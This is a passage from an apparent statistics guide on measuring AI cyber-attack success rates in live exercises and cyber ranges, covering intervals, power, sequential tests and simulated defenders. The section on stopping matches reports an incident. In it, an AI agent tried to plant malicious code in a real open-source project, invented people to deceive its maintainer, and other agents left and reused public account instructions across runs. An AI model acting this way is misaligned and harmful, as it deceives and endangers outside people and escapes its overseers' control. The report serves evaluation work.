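An attacker that wins a third of its matches on average may almost never beat some teams. If the organiser happens to pick one of those teams, 24 failures are unsurprising. To rule out an average win rate of 5% with four matches per team, the organiser would need 20 teams and 80 matches.

### The interval around a success rate

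The **exact interval**, or Clopper–Pearson interval, applies the same reasoning to any number of successes. For 3 successes in 10, it runs from 7%, the rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, to 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Wilson's method gives a narrower interval, from 11% to 60%, but the exact method guarantees that the interval will contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

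AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones range in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that success rate is 26% to 88%. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint each completed the same range in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI says that later versions of a model can noticeably change estimates of what it can do. But Fisher's test comparing the newer checkpoint's 6 of 10 on The Last Ones with the earlier one's 3 of 10 gives a p-value of 0.37, so these results alone do not show that the newer checkpoint is better. The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never solved it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a combined test of both ranges gives a p-value of 0.07. That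 makes an improvement likely, but its size is very uncertain.

All these intervals apply only to the same undefended network and the same token budget. Mythos Preview was still improving with more tokens at the 100-million limit, so a larger budget might have raised its success rate. A human team defending the network might have lowered it.

Incomplete runs can also change the limits. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished on Zero Energy, AISI's harder range, but that an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The 11 completed runs give a lower limit of 76% on the success rate (at 95% confidence, like the upper limits for failures). Counting the interrupted run as a failure lowers it to 66%. Mathur describes the problem as unrelated to the model, which is a good reason to leave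 the run out, but reporting both figures would show how much the limit depends on that choice.

The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy. After five failures, success rates of up to 45% would still be plausible, and after ten, rates of up to 26%. AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version of the range, one inside the network and one outside. It will need separate runs for each, because an attacker's success rate from inside the network is a poor guide to its rate from outside.

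An organiser can use the standard error to calculate how many matches a given margin of error requires. Near a 50% success rate, a 95% margin of error of 20 percentage points requires 24 independent matches, 10 points requires 96, and 5 points requires 384.

### Comparing two attackers

Suppose attacker A's true success rate is 60% and attacker B's is 30%. An observed difference is significant at the 0.05 level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 from zero. With n matches per attacker, the standard error is √[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7)/n], or √(0.45/n). The true difference is 0.30, so 0.30 = 2.80 × √(0.45/n), which gives about 39 matches per attacker.

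The usual formula is slightly more precise, because it calculates the 1.96 threshold as if the attackers were equally good. It gives 42 matches per attacker, or 84 in all. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and needs nearly 50 per attacker. The table gives the usual formula's results for other pairs of rates, again for 80% power.

| True success rates | Matches per attacker |
|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 356 |
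| 10% and 25% | 100 |
| 25% and 50% | 58 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 |
| 25% and 80% | 12 |

The 24-match exercise, with 12 matches for each attacker, can therefore reliably detect a difference only if one attacker is far better than the other. AISI's ten runs per model have a similar limit. If two models had true rates of 30% and 60% on The Last Ones, Fisher's test would find a significant difference in only 12% of such comparisons. It would reach 80% power only for gaps of about 70 percentage points or more, such as 15% against 85%.

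### Why extra runs can't make up for too few teams

Extra runs against the same teams soon add little information, so power rises towards a ceiling below 100%. Suppose attackers A and B have true rates of 60% and 30%, each faces a different six teams, and the correlation between matches against the same team is 0.2. If the team averages are roughly bell-shaped, a t-test on them has about the following power.

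| Matches per team | Total matches | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 25% |
| 4 | 48 | 35% |
| 10 | 120 | 46% |
| 100 | 1,200 | 58% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 60% |

Increasing the number of matches from 120 to 1,200 adds 12 percentage points of power. Doubling the number of teams to 12 per attacker is much more effective. With two matches per team, 48 matches then give 48% power, more than 120 matches give with the original teams. Reaching 80% power requires at least nine teams per attacker, however many matches each team plays. With 12 teams per attacker, it takes ten matches per team, and with 17 it takes four.

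When both attackers meet the same teams, the ceiling depends instead on how much A's lead over B varies from team to team.

Formulas like these become unreliable when there are few teams, some of which may drop out or learn from their matches. The organiser can estimate power by simulation instead. Take the paired version of the 24-match exercise, again with true rates of 60% and 30% and a correlation of 0.2. Those assumptions imply that a team has a 22% chance of losing to both attackers, 38% of losing only to A, 8% of losing only to B, and 32% of stopping both. The organiser then:

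1. draws one of these four results at random for each of the 12 teams;
2. calculates McNemar's p-value from the teams that lost to only one attacker;
3. repeats both steps thousands of times and counts how often the p-value is below 0.05.

This case is simple enough to check exactly by working through the probabilities of every possible split, which gives a power of 15%. The simulation should give a result close to that. To allow for withdrawals or learning, the organiser only has to change the first step of the simulation, whereas the exact calculation would quickly become unmanageable.

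The paired exercise needs about 37 teams and 74 matches to reach 80% power, by the standard formula for paired yes-or-no results. Using separate teams would take ten more matches and, more importantly, 84 teams.

### When a small exercise does find a difference

Low power also makes significant results misleading. McNemar's test requires at least six splitting teams for significance, so the smallest significant lead in the paired exercise is 6/12, or 50 percentage points, although A's true lead is 30. An organiser who reports only significant results will therefore always exaggerate A's lead. The average lead in those results is 56 points, nearly twice the true one.

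If the true difference is smaller, the exaggeration is worse, and the result may point the wrong way. Suppose A's true rate is 35% and B's is 30%. Fewer than 1% of exercises would produce a significant difference, and all of those would show a lead of at least 50 points, ten or more times the real one. In about one in seven of them, B would appear to be the better attacker. Statisticians call exaggeration a **type M error**, for magnitude, and a result in the wrong direction a **type S error**, for sign.

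An organiser can calculate both risks before the exercise, using a difference that other evidence makes plausible. The difference observed in the exercise is unsuitable because it may be exaggerated. Suppose 12 teams produced a lead of 56 points, but the true lead was 30. A follow-up planned to detect a 56-point lead would be far too small.

A significant result from 12 teams can still be worth reporting, with its interval and without treating the observed lead as the likely true lead. The organiser should also report exercises that find no significant difference, with their intervals, because otherwise readers will see only the exaggerated results.

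### Showing that two attackers are equally good

To show that an AI attacker's success rate is equivalent to that of human attackers within a margin, such as 10 percentage points, the organiser runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the AI's rate is at least 10 points lower than the humans', and the other that it is at least 10 points higher. If the organiser can reject both at the 0.05 level, the rates are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10 points.

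If both true rates are 30%, an **equivalence test** with a margin of 10 points needs about 360 matches per side for 80% power. Showing only that the AI is not worse by more than the margin needs about 260 per side, because it uses just one of the equivalence test's two one-sided tests. With a margin of 20 points, these numbers fall to about 90 and 65. In the 24-match exercise, with 12 matches per side, the 90% interval for the difference in rates is about ±31 points, so it would not fit inside a 20-point margin even if the observed rates were identical.

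Tung and colleagues used an equivalence test in CIDeX 2025, a critical infrastructure defence exercise, but they compared training scenarios rather than attackers' success rates. AEGIS uses language models to find a working sequence of attacks through a network to which it has full access. The researchers tested whether defenders found its attack paths as useful for training as ones written by human experts. Six blue teams each faced three scenarios over three days. Two were written by humans and were the same for every team. The other came from AEGIS, with three teams facing one scenario and three facing another.

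The participants did not know which scenario came from the AI. The next day, they rated each one on seven-point scales for how much they learned and how engaging, believable and challenging it was. Of the 129 participants, 75 gave usable answers, for a total of 225 ratings.

Tung and colleagues set the margin at ±0.5 standard deviations, which they describe as a commonly accepted threshold on such scales. All four 90% intervals fell inside it. The interval for perceived learning came closest to the limit, running from −0.27 to 0.22.

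The ratings do seem similar, and the blinding makes the result more convincing. But the 225 ratings carry less information than 225 independent ones would, because teammates faced the same attack together. The equivalence tests used random effects for participants, which do not account for what teammates have in common. If teammates' reported differences had a correlation of about 0.13, an interval based on six teams would reach −0.5, the edge of the margin. This approximation assumes teams of equal size and uses Student's t distribution. There were also only two AI-written and two human-written scenarios, too few for a claim about AI-written scenarios in general.

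AEGIS's scenarios received the same ratings as the human ones but broke into fewer machines, three and four compared with 11 and 28. Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler attacks may be enough for training. For someone assessing how dangerous AI attackers are, the number of machines broken into matters more than the ratings.

A margin of half a standard deviation would also be too wide for success rates. Near a 50% success rate, it equals 25 percentage points, so an attacker that wins 40% of its matches would count as equivalent to one that wins 60%.

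### Getting more from each match with graded outcomes

An organiser can reduce the number of matches needed by recording how far the attacker got instead of only whether it reached the goal. Suppose progress through the network follows a bell curve, and reaching the goal means passing a certain point on it. If half the attacks succeed, recording only success or failure takes about 1.6 times as many matches to detect a small change in progress as measuring progress directly. The factor rises to 1.9 if 25% succeed and 2.9 if 10% succeed.

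Comparing rates of 30% and 60%, for example, would take about 27 matches per attacker with a graded outcome and 42 without one. This saving assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve, which may not be true of real attacks. Many runs may stall at the same difficult step, and the count would then cluster at a few values.

AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two of its ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. None of the models had completed either range, so a yes-or-no outcome would have given all seven a score of zero. Counting completed steps showed that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used, without levelling off.

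Counting steps also gives a clearer comparison between Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 than counting completed runs. Mythos completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and Opus in none of 10, which is not a significant difference (Fisher's test, p = 0.21). On average, Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 16. A t-test would find that six-step difference significant if the standard deviation between runs was below about 6.4 steps.

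The shaded bands in AISI's charts run from the lowest to the highest result at each token budget. They do not show the standard deviation, and readers can easily mistake them for confidence intervals. Such a band tends to get wider as runs are added, whereas a confidence interval gets narrower. For bell-shaped results, the band is on average about 2.3 standard deviations wide with five runs and 3.1 with ten. Models with only five runs at the full budget will therefore tend to have narrower bands, even though their averages are less certain. For a model with ten runs, dividing the width of the band by about 10 gives a rough standard error for the average.

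Graded outcomes are also useful when attackers nearly always succeed. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so their success rates can't show which is better. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, according to Help Net Security, and GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than half as much per run.

In April 2026, AISI warned that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. Its tests of individual hacking skills had the same problem. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, each with an estimated length of at least eight hours, on every attempt. More attempts at those tasks would add almost nothing to a claim about long tasks in general. Counting each task once, six successes out of six give a lower limit of 61% on the success rate, assuming the six tasks are representative.

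A more detailed score doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. An attacker that completes 20 of 32 steps in every run would score higher on average than one that completes all 32 in half its runs and 6 in the others, although only the second ever takes over the network. The organiser should therefore choose one main outcome before the exercise and report the rate of complete success alongside any graded score. Graded scores also don't remove the differences between teams, so those differences still limit statistical power.

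### The sizes that studies have reached

Studies have included many more runs than defending teams or networks. The table counts teams and networks, because those matter for claims about defenders and networks in general.

| Study | Defenders | Networks or machines | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, The Last Ones | None | 1 | 10 per model |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Automated protection only | 1 | 12 by GPT-6.2 Astra |
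| PacketViper | Automated product | 1 test network | 4 |
| *Cybersecurity AI* | AI agents | 19 | 23 matches |
| *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* | IT staff who let the attacks continue | 1 | 10 people, and one run of each AI entry |
| *Bounded Reasoning* | 80 individuals | 1 | 3,200 rounds |
| *AEGIS* | 6 teams | 1 | 4 attack scenarios |

*Bounded Reasoning* had the most human defenders, but each played a simplified game alone online. *AEGIS* is the only study in the table in which human teams defended a realistic network, and it had six teams. None of the studies had enough human teams to distinguish an attacker with a 30% success rate from one with a 60% success rate.

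Large military exercises come closer to having enough teams. If each of the 41 nations in Locked Shields 2026 provided one team and each team faced both attackers, the exercise would have slightly more than the 37 teams a paired comparison needs. But the organisers would have to run 82 live matches, and the result would still apply only to the networks they built.

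## Stopping early and adapting as results arrive

The match numbers in the previous section assume that the organiser fixes the total in advance and analyses the results once. However, live results arrive one match at a time, and if an attacker wins its first four matches, the question may already be settled. Stopping early can save a good part of the budget, but it requires a statistical test designed for early stopping.

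### Why repeated looks mislead

If an organiser tests the difference between two attackers several times as matches accumulate, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, each extra test raises the probability of finding a significant difference between attackers who are equally good. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the resulting false-positive rates for equally spaced tests on normally distributed data.

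| Number of looks at the 5% level | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

An organiser who keeps testing for a difference as results arrive, and never stops, is certain to find one eventually, even if none exists. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated the probability of such false findings for both yes-or-no and normally distributed outcomes. In a later survey cited in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

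Repeated testing raises the false-positive rate less in small exercises with yes-or-no results, because an exact test on a few matches has a false-positive rate well below 5%. Suppose an attacker's true success rate is 20%, and the organiser tests whether it is higher than 20% after 6, 12, 18 and 24 matches. The chance of a false positive is 5.6%, compared with 3.6% for a single test after 24. This protection disappears with hundreds of results. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports false-positive rates above 8% for two tests and above 11% for four.

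### Wald's test, match by match

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test in which the experimenter decides after every observation whether to stop. Suppose the organiser of the invented exercise wants to know whether the attacker succeeds 20% or 50% of the time. The organiser accepts a 5% risk of concluding 50% when the truth is 20%, and a 20% risk of the opposite mistake.

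A success is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely at a 50% success rate as at 20%, and a failure is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios over all matches measures how strongly the results favour 50% over 20%. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a running total, to which each success adds 0.916 and from which each failure subtracts 0.470.

The error rates determine when to stop. The test should reach its upper limit 80% of the time if the rate is 50%, and only 5% of the time if it is 20%, so results at that limit should be about 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely under a 50% rate as under a 20% rate. The upper limit is therefore ln(16) = 2.77. Similarly, the lower limit is ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. Four straight successes bring the total to 3.67 and end the exercise, while three bring it to 2.75, just below the limit. Four straight failures also end it, at −1.88.

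A fixed design that keeps both risks within the same limits needs 17 matches, and we would conclude that the success rate is 50% if at least seven were successes. Wald's test usually needs fewer matches.

| True success rate | Average number of matches | Still undecided after 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0 | 3% |
| 35% | about 15 | 15% |
| 50% | 11.5 | 7% |

The saving is slightly larger than the table shows, because the total usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. The actual risks are therefore about 3% and 15%, and a fixed design with risks that low needs about 20 matches. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when either hypothesis is true.

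The test averages 9 or 11.5 matches, but there is no limit on how long any one exercise can run, and the test is slowest when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. An organiser with 24 matches therefore needs a rule for what to report if the test has not reached a decision by the last one. Reporting "undecided" is honest but lowers the chance of detecting a 50% rate from 85% to 79%.

Early stopping also distorts the estimated success rate, because exercises with lucky results end soonest. If the true rate is 50%, the exercises that reach the upper limit show an average success rate of about 62%.

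### Limits for a few planned looks

Deciding whether to stop after every match is often impractical, because the next team may already be scheduled. **Group-sequential** designs test the results a set number of times, at planned points, with a stricter threshold than a single test would use. Pocock's version uses the same threshold each time. With five tests, the organiser stops only if the p-value is below 0.0158, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

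Pocock applied this rule to a lymphoma trial. At the fifth and last look, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one drug combination and 31 of 59 to the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant with a single analysis but was not under the five-look rule. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

The O'Brien-Fleming design starts with very strict limits and then relaxes them. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* (Stallard, Todd and colleagues, 2020) gives both sets of limits as the number of standard errors by which a treatment must lead.

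| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

O'Brien and Fleming's last limit is close to the 1.96 that a single test would use, so their design loses little power, but it rarely stops at the first look. Pocock's design stops sooner when the difference is large but needs more matches when it is not. A fixed design needs 42 matches per attacker to tell rates of 30% and 60% apart. With five looks, the maximum rises to about 44 under O'Brien and Fleming's limits and 52 under Pocock's. The protocol in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, a trial in intensive care, also needed only a small increase for three O'Brien–Fleming analyses, from 546 to 560 planned patients.

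These limits assume that averages follow a bell curve, which they do not after only five matches. With so few matches, the organiser should calculate the error rates exactly from the probabilities of every possible sequence of wins and losses.

### Betting against a hypothesis

Group-sequential designs require the organiser to fix the number of looks and the final size. **Anytime-valid** tests, which Ramdas and colleagues review, require neither. They treat a test as a series of bets against the hypothesis. If a gambler makes a lot of money at odds that would be fair under the hypothesis, that is good evidence that the hypothesis is wrong.

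Suppose the hypothesis is that the attacker succeeds at most 20% of the time. The organiser starts with an imaginary $1 and bets all the money on each match. A success multiplies it by 2.5 and a failure multiplies it by 0.625. If the true rate is 20%, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the organiser gains nothing on average. By a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville's, the chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 is then at most one in 20. The organiser can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5% level whenever the total reaches $20. This remains valid even if the organiser checks the total after every match or adds matches because a sponsor has found more money.

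The multipliers are the same ratios as in Wald's test, but here the organiser never concludes that the hypothesis is true and can keep playing after a bad start. Within 24 matches, this test has an 85% chance of detecting a true rate of 50%. A fixed test after all 24 would have a 92% chance, so being able to stop at any time lowers power by seven percentage points.

The multipliers in this example suit an attacker with a true success rate of 50%. The money would barely grow against one that succeeds 35% of the time. The organiser can change the bet as results come in, as long as each bet is placed before its match. Trying several betting strategies on the same results and reporting the most profitable one is cheating, which Ramdas and colleagues call "e-hacking".

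A paired comparison works the same way, with a bet on each team that loses to only one attacker. If the organiser stakes half the money on A each time, the total grows by half when the team loses only to A and halves when it loses only to B. To reach $20, eight such teams in a row must lose only to A, two more than McNemar's test needs. Staking everything would take only five, but a single team that lost only to B would leave nothing to bet with.

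### What early stopping saved in robot trials

Robotics researchers face a similar shortage of trials, since a person has to reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of policies, the programs that control a robot, by how often each completes a task. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and an error rate. The paper's method, STEP, then calculates in advance whether to stop at every possible pair of success counts. It spreads the permitted risk of a false positive evenly over the trials.

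Snyder and colleagues first ran a standard fixed-size test repeatedly on simulated results, and its false-positive rate exceeded the 5% limit. Three other methods stayed within the limit: STEP, an anytime-valid test, and an older method by Lai. They then applied these three methods to data from robots and a simulator.

| Comparison | Success rates over all trials | Trials per policy before a decision |
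|---|---|---|
| One policy on familiar and unfamiliar spills | 80% and 28% | 7 to 14 |
| Folding a towel, before and after more training | 56% and 92% | 17 to 23 |
| Putting an aubergine in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 125 to 192 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | No decision after 100 |

The anytime-valid test was as fast as the others when the gap was large, but it was the slowest on the aubergine task, where it needed 192 trials and STEP needed 131. For the carrot task, Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident decision would take at most about 500 trials.

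An organiser with 24 live matches, 12 for each attacker, could therefore expect an early decision only if the gap were around 50 points. STEP also assumes independent trials. The towel experiment ran ten trials from each of five starting positions, so it provides only five replicates for a claim about towels in any position.

### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Many Bayesian statisticians think that looking at results during a trial requires no statistical correction. Suppose an organiser considers an attacker win rate of 20% as likely as one of 50%, and the attacker then wins four matches in a row. The odds in favour of 50% become 2.5⁴, or about 39 to 1. They are the same whether the organiser planned four matches or stopped because the result looked convincing, since the stopping plan does not change the probability of four straight wins at either rate. Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential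 Medical Trials*, argued on similar grounds that error rates over hypothetical repetitions have no place in interpreting data.

Advocates of controlling error rates reply that a procedure can be coherent and still mislead regularly. Suppose an organiser starts with no preference between attackers A and B and stops as soon as the probability that A is better reaches 97.5%. If the attackers are equal, the organiser will wrongly favour A 2.5% of the time with one look at the results and about 7% of the time with five. Stallard and colleagues calculate that, with five looks, raising the threshold to 99.2% brings the rate back to 2.5% and gives exactly Pocock's stopping rule. O'Brien and Fleming's rule corresponds to a prior so pessimistic that Stallard and colleagues think hardly anyone who held it would run the trial.

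Whether repeated looks at the results cause too many errors depends on the prior. If it matches the mix of attackers that organisers really meet, 97.5% of the conclusions reached at 97.5% posterior probability will be right, however often anyone looks. If it makes large differences too plausible, frequent looks will lead organisers to report many differences that don't exist. Nobody has enough records of live matches to derive a good prior for a new AI attacker, so an organiser who prefers Bayesian methods should still simulate how often the stopping rule errs. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* takes the same position for medicine, and its primary concern is controlling the overall error rate.

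Such a simulation needs to cover a range of success rates. Stallard and colleagues found that when the analyst gives each treatment its own prior, no threshold controls the error rate for every possible success rate in the control group.

### Looking after each team

All these tests assume that each new result is independent, but results from repeated matches against the same team are correlated. Suppose the attacker's average success rate is 20% and the correlation between matches against the same team is 0.2. The probability of four wins in a row is 0.16% against four different teams, but 1.8% against a single team if teams' rates follow a beta distribution, because that team may be weak. Wald's test would stop after four straight wins in either case and conclude that the rate is 50%.

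The organiser should therefore update the test only after finishing with a team. In a betting test, the organiser then multiplies the money by 1 + 1.875 × (X − 0.2), where X is the share of matches that the attacker won against that team. The multiplier is 2.5 for a team that loses every match and 0.625 for a team that stops every attack, as before, and 1.56 for a team that loses two of four. If the average rate is 20%, the expected multiplier is 1, however similar a team's results are to one another. Seven teams that each lose half their matches would bring the total to $23, enough to reject the hypothesis.

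This protection requires the organiser to draw the teams at random. It also requires results to arrive before the next decision, which is less likely when several teams play at once. If the organiser decides to stop after an interim look while two teams are still playing, the organiser should add their results and report the combined figure. Without them, the reported figure would keep the luck that helped the test cross its limit.

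Interim scores should stay secret until the last match is over. Pocock warned that repeated reports of interim results can change how the doctors in a trial behave. Similarly, a hospital IT department may bring in extra staff or give up sooner if it hears that the attacker has won every match so far.

### Choosing the next opponent

An organiser can use early results to choose the attacker's next opponent as well as to decide when to stop. A match between very unequal opponents gives little information because the result is largely predictable. In the model of attacker and team strengths, the information a match gives about the attacker's strength is p(1 − p), where p is the attacker's chance of winning. This is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when p is 10%. If the teams' strengths are already known, 24 matches at even odds therefore give as precise an estimate of an attacker's strength as 67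 matches that it has a 10% chance of winning.

If the organiser always matches attackers with opponents of equal strength, a weak attacker and a strong one will both win about half their matches, so their raw success rates don't indicate which is stronger. The comparison has to rely on the strengths of their opponents, so the conclusion depends on the statistical model and on how well earlier matches measured those teams.

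Suppose half of all hospitals have security staff on duty at night, and the attacker succeeds against 10% of them. It succeeds against 50% of the others, so its average rate is 30%. An organiser who sends it only to hospitals without night staff, because those matches are the closest, will report 50%. Dividing the 24 matches between the two groups and averaging the two rates avoids this error. The most precise division is 15 matches against hospitals without night staff and nine against those with them, which gives a standard error of 8.2 points, compared with 8.4 for twelve against each. Favouring close matches therefore barely improves an estimate of the average rate, although it helps a great deal in measuring the attacker's strength.

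The choice of opponents can also invalidate a sequential test. Ramdas and colleagues note that a gambler may switch to a different experiment between rounds, but only if the hypothesis still determines fair odds for the new one. The hypothesis that attackers A and B are equally good against every team meets this condition, because each is equally likely to be the only one to beat the chosen team. The hypothesis that an attacker's average success rate across teams is at most 20% does not, because a weak team may lose half its matches while the average stays at 20%. An organiser who seeks out weak teams will then, on average, win bets against the hypothesis even though it is true.

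### When something else stops the match

Outages and safety incidents also end matches at unplanned times. In July 2026, security staff at AISI noticed unusual data leaving a system where the institute was testing AI agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it. AISI terminated all evaluation runs within an hour of the alert. It later found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, which involved seven models and two cyber ranges.

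The simplest analysis, which drops halted runs and calculates success rates from the rest, can give biased results. Halted runs, like the missing matches of teams that withdraw after a heavy defeat, may be missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a run being missing depends on how it would have ended. Running more matches does not correct this bias. Suppose an attacker would win 40% of its matches if all were completed, but its aggressive methods lead the judge to halt 30% of the matches it would win and only 5% of the others. Its success rate in the completed matches would be 33%.

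The AISI incident looks closer to this case than to a power cut. Dropping the ten runs would remove 9 of 43 results (21%) for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to persistence on a hard task, which probably also affects how often a model succeeds. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Those runs tested a different scenario, so an analyst can reasonably separate them, as long as the choice depends on the faulty prompt and not on what the agent did.

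Halting every run at once is more likely to interrupt long runs. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took nearly three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's, so a shutdown would interrupt GPT-6 Astra's runs nearly three times as often for the same number of runs. The incident also undermined the independence that every test in this section needs, because restarting an agent from scratch does not erase what an earlier one left on the internet. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

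Reporting a range of possible results is more honest than reporting a single corrected figure. Suppose that in the invented exercise the attacker wins five of 20 completed matches, and the organiser halts four others for safety. The attacker's win rate in the completed matches is 25%. Counting all four halted matches as losses lowers the rate to 21%, and counting them all as wins raises it to 38%. A claim that holds at both ends of that range does not depend on why the matches were halted.

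In a sequential test, the organiser can count each halted match against the claim being tested. A halted match counts as an attacker failure if the aim is to show that the attacker's success rate exceeds 20%, and as an attacker success if the aim is to show that the rate is low. An anytime-valid test then remains valid even if the incident that halted the match ends the whole exercise. A halt caused by the attacker is also a result, and recording only wins and losses would omit it. That was the finding that mattered most to AISI in July.

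## Adding cheap simulated-defender runs to scarce live matches

A simulated defender, software that stands in for a human defending team, can play hundreds of matches in the time people take to play a dozen. But it may be easier or harder to beat than people, in which case adding its matches to the live ones gives a precise but biased estimate of how well the attacker does against people.

Suppose that in the invented 24-match exercise attacker A wins 3 of its 12 live matches, each against a different team. The organiser also runs A against a simulated defender 400 times, and A wins 200. Pooling all 412 results gives a success rate of 49%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. We can learn almost nothing from this figure about human teams, because 97% of the results came from the simulated defender.

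### Correcting the simulated average

The organiser can use the simulated runs without their bias by running some conditions both ways. A condition here is a full description of an opponent, such as a hospital's network, staffing and monitoring software. The organiser:

1. draws 400 conditions at random from the population that the claim covers, and runs A against a simulated defender in each;
2. draws another 12 at random, and in each runs A against the real team and against a simulated defender set up to resemble it;
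3. adds the average live-minus-simulated difference over the 12 to the simulated average over the 400.

Suppose A wins 5 of the 12 simulated matches on the paired conditions and 3 of the 12 live ones. The average difference, live minus simulated, is −2/12, or about −17 points, so the corrected estimate is 50% − 17 = 33%. This is higher than the 25% from the live matches alone because the 12 paired conditions look harder than average: the simulated success rate was 42% on them and 50% on the other 400.

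The corrected estimate is unbiased no matter how unrealistic the simulated defender is. Let S be A's average success rate against simulated defenders over the whole population, and L its average rate against the real teams. Over many repetitions of the exercise, the mean simulated success rate across the 400 conditions averages S and the paired difference averages L − S, so their sum averages L.

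This argument fails if the 12 live conditions are not a random sample from the same population as the 400. If only hospitals with keen security staff volunteer, the paired difference measures the gap for those hospitals. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same correction for robots, avoids this problem by drawing all the conditions first and then choosing at random which ones get a real trial.

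The variance of the corrected estimate is the variance of the paired differences divided by 12, plus the variance of the simulated results divided by 400. If A's three live wins all came on conditions where it also won in simulation, the standard error is 11 points, compared with 12.5 from the live matches alone. The 412 simulated runs therefore improve precision only slightly.

Survey statisticians call this calculation the difference estimator. Simulation researchers use a close relative, the **control variate**, which is a quantity that is correlated with the outcome and whose average they know almost exactly. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from averages to many other quantities and allowed the predictions to come from any machine-learning system, as long as the system is independent of the data used to correct its predictions.

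### Choosing how much weight to give the simulator

If simulated results are unrelated to live ones, subtracting them only adds noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the simulated results by a weight λ:

estimate = live average + λ × (simulated average over the 400 − simulated average over the 12).

A weight of 1 gives the correction above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The bracketed term averages zero over many exercises, so the estimate is unbiased for any weight the organiser fixes in advance. In the example, a weight of 0.6 gives 25% + 0.6 × 8.3 = 30%.

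With ample simulation, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²)/n,

where σ_Y² and σ_f² are the variances of live and simulated results, ρ is their correlation across conditions and n is the number of live matches. The best weight is λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, which reduces the variance to σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n. The n live matches are then worth n/(1 − ρ²) ordinary ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 matches are worth 12/0.75 = 16, and with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth 12/0.36 = 33. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, state this as a rule of thumb: the number of expensive observations a study needs falls by a share equal to the squared correlation.

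Nobody knows the best weight before the exercise, and 12 matches are too few to estimate it well. The table shows what 12 live matches are worth under different ways of choosing the weight, assuming ample simulated runs and equal variance in live and simulated results. The last two columns also assume bell-shaped data.

| Correlation | Best weight, known | Weight fixed at 1 | Weight fixed at 0.5 | Weight estimated from the 12 matches | Weight estimated by cross-fitting |
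|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 30 | 27 | 24 | 17 |

The estimated weights follow formulas from *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025). At zero correlation the best weight is zero, but a weight estimated from 12 matches will rarely be exactly zero, so the simulator adds noise. Using it then loses as much precision as dropping one or two live matches. Under these formulas the simulator helps only if the correlation is above 0.32, or above 0.5 with cross-fitting, in which the analyst estimates the weight from one half of the matches and applies it to the other half.

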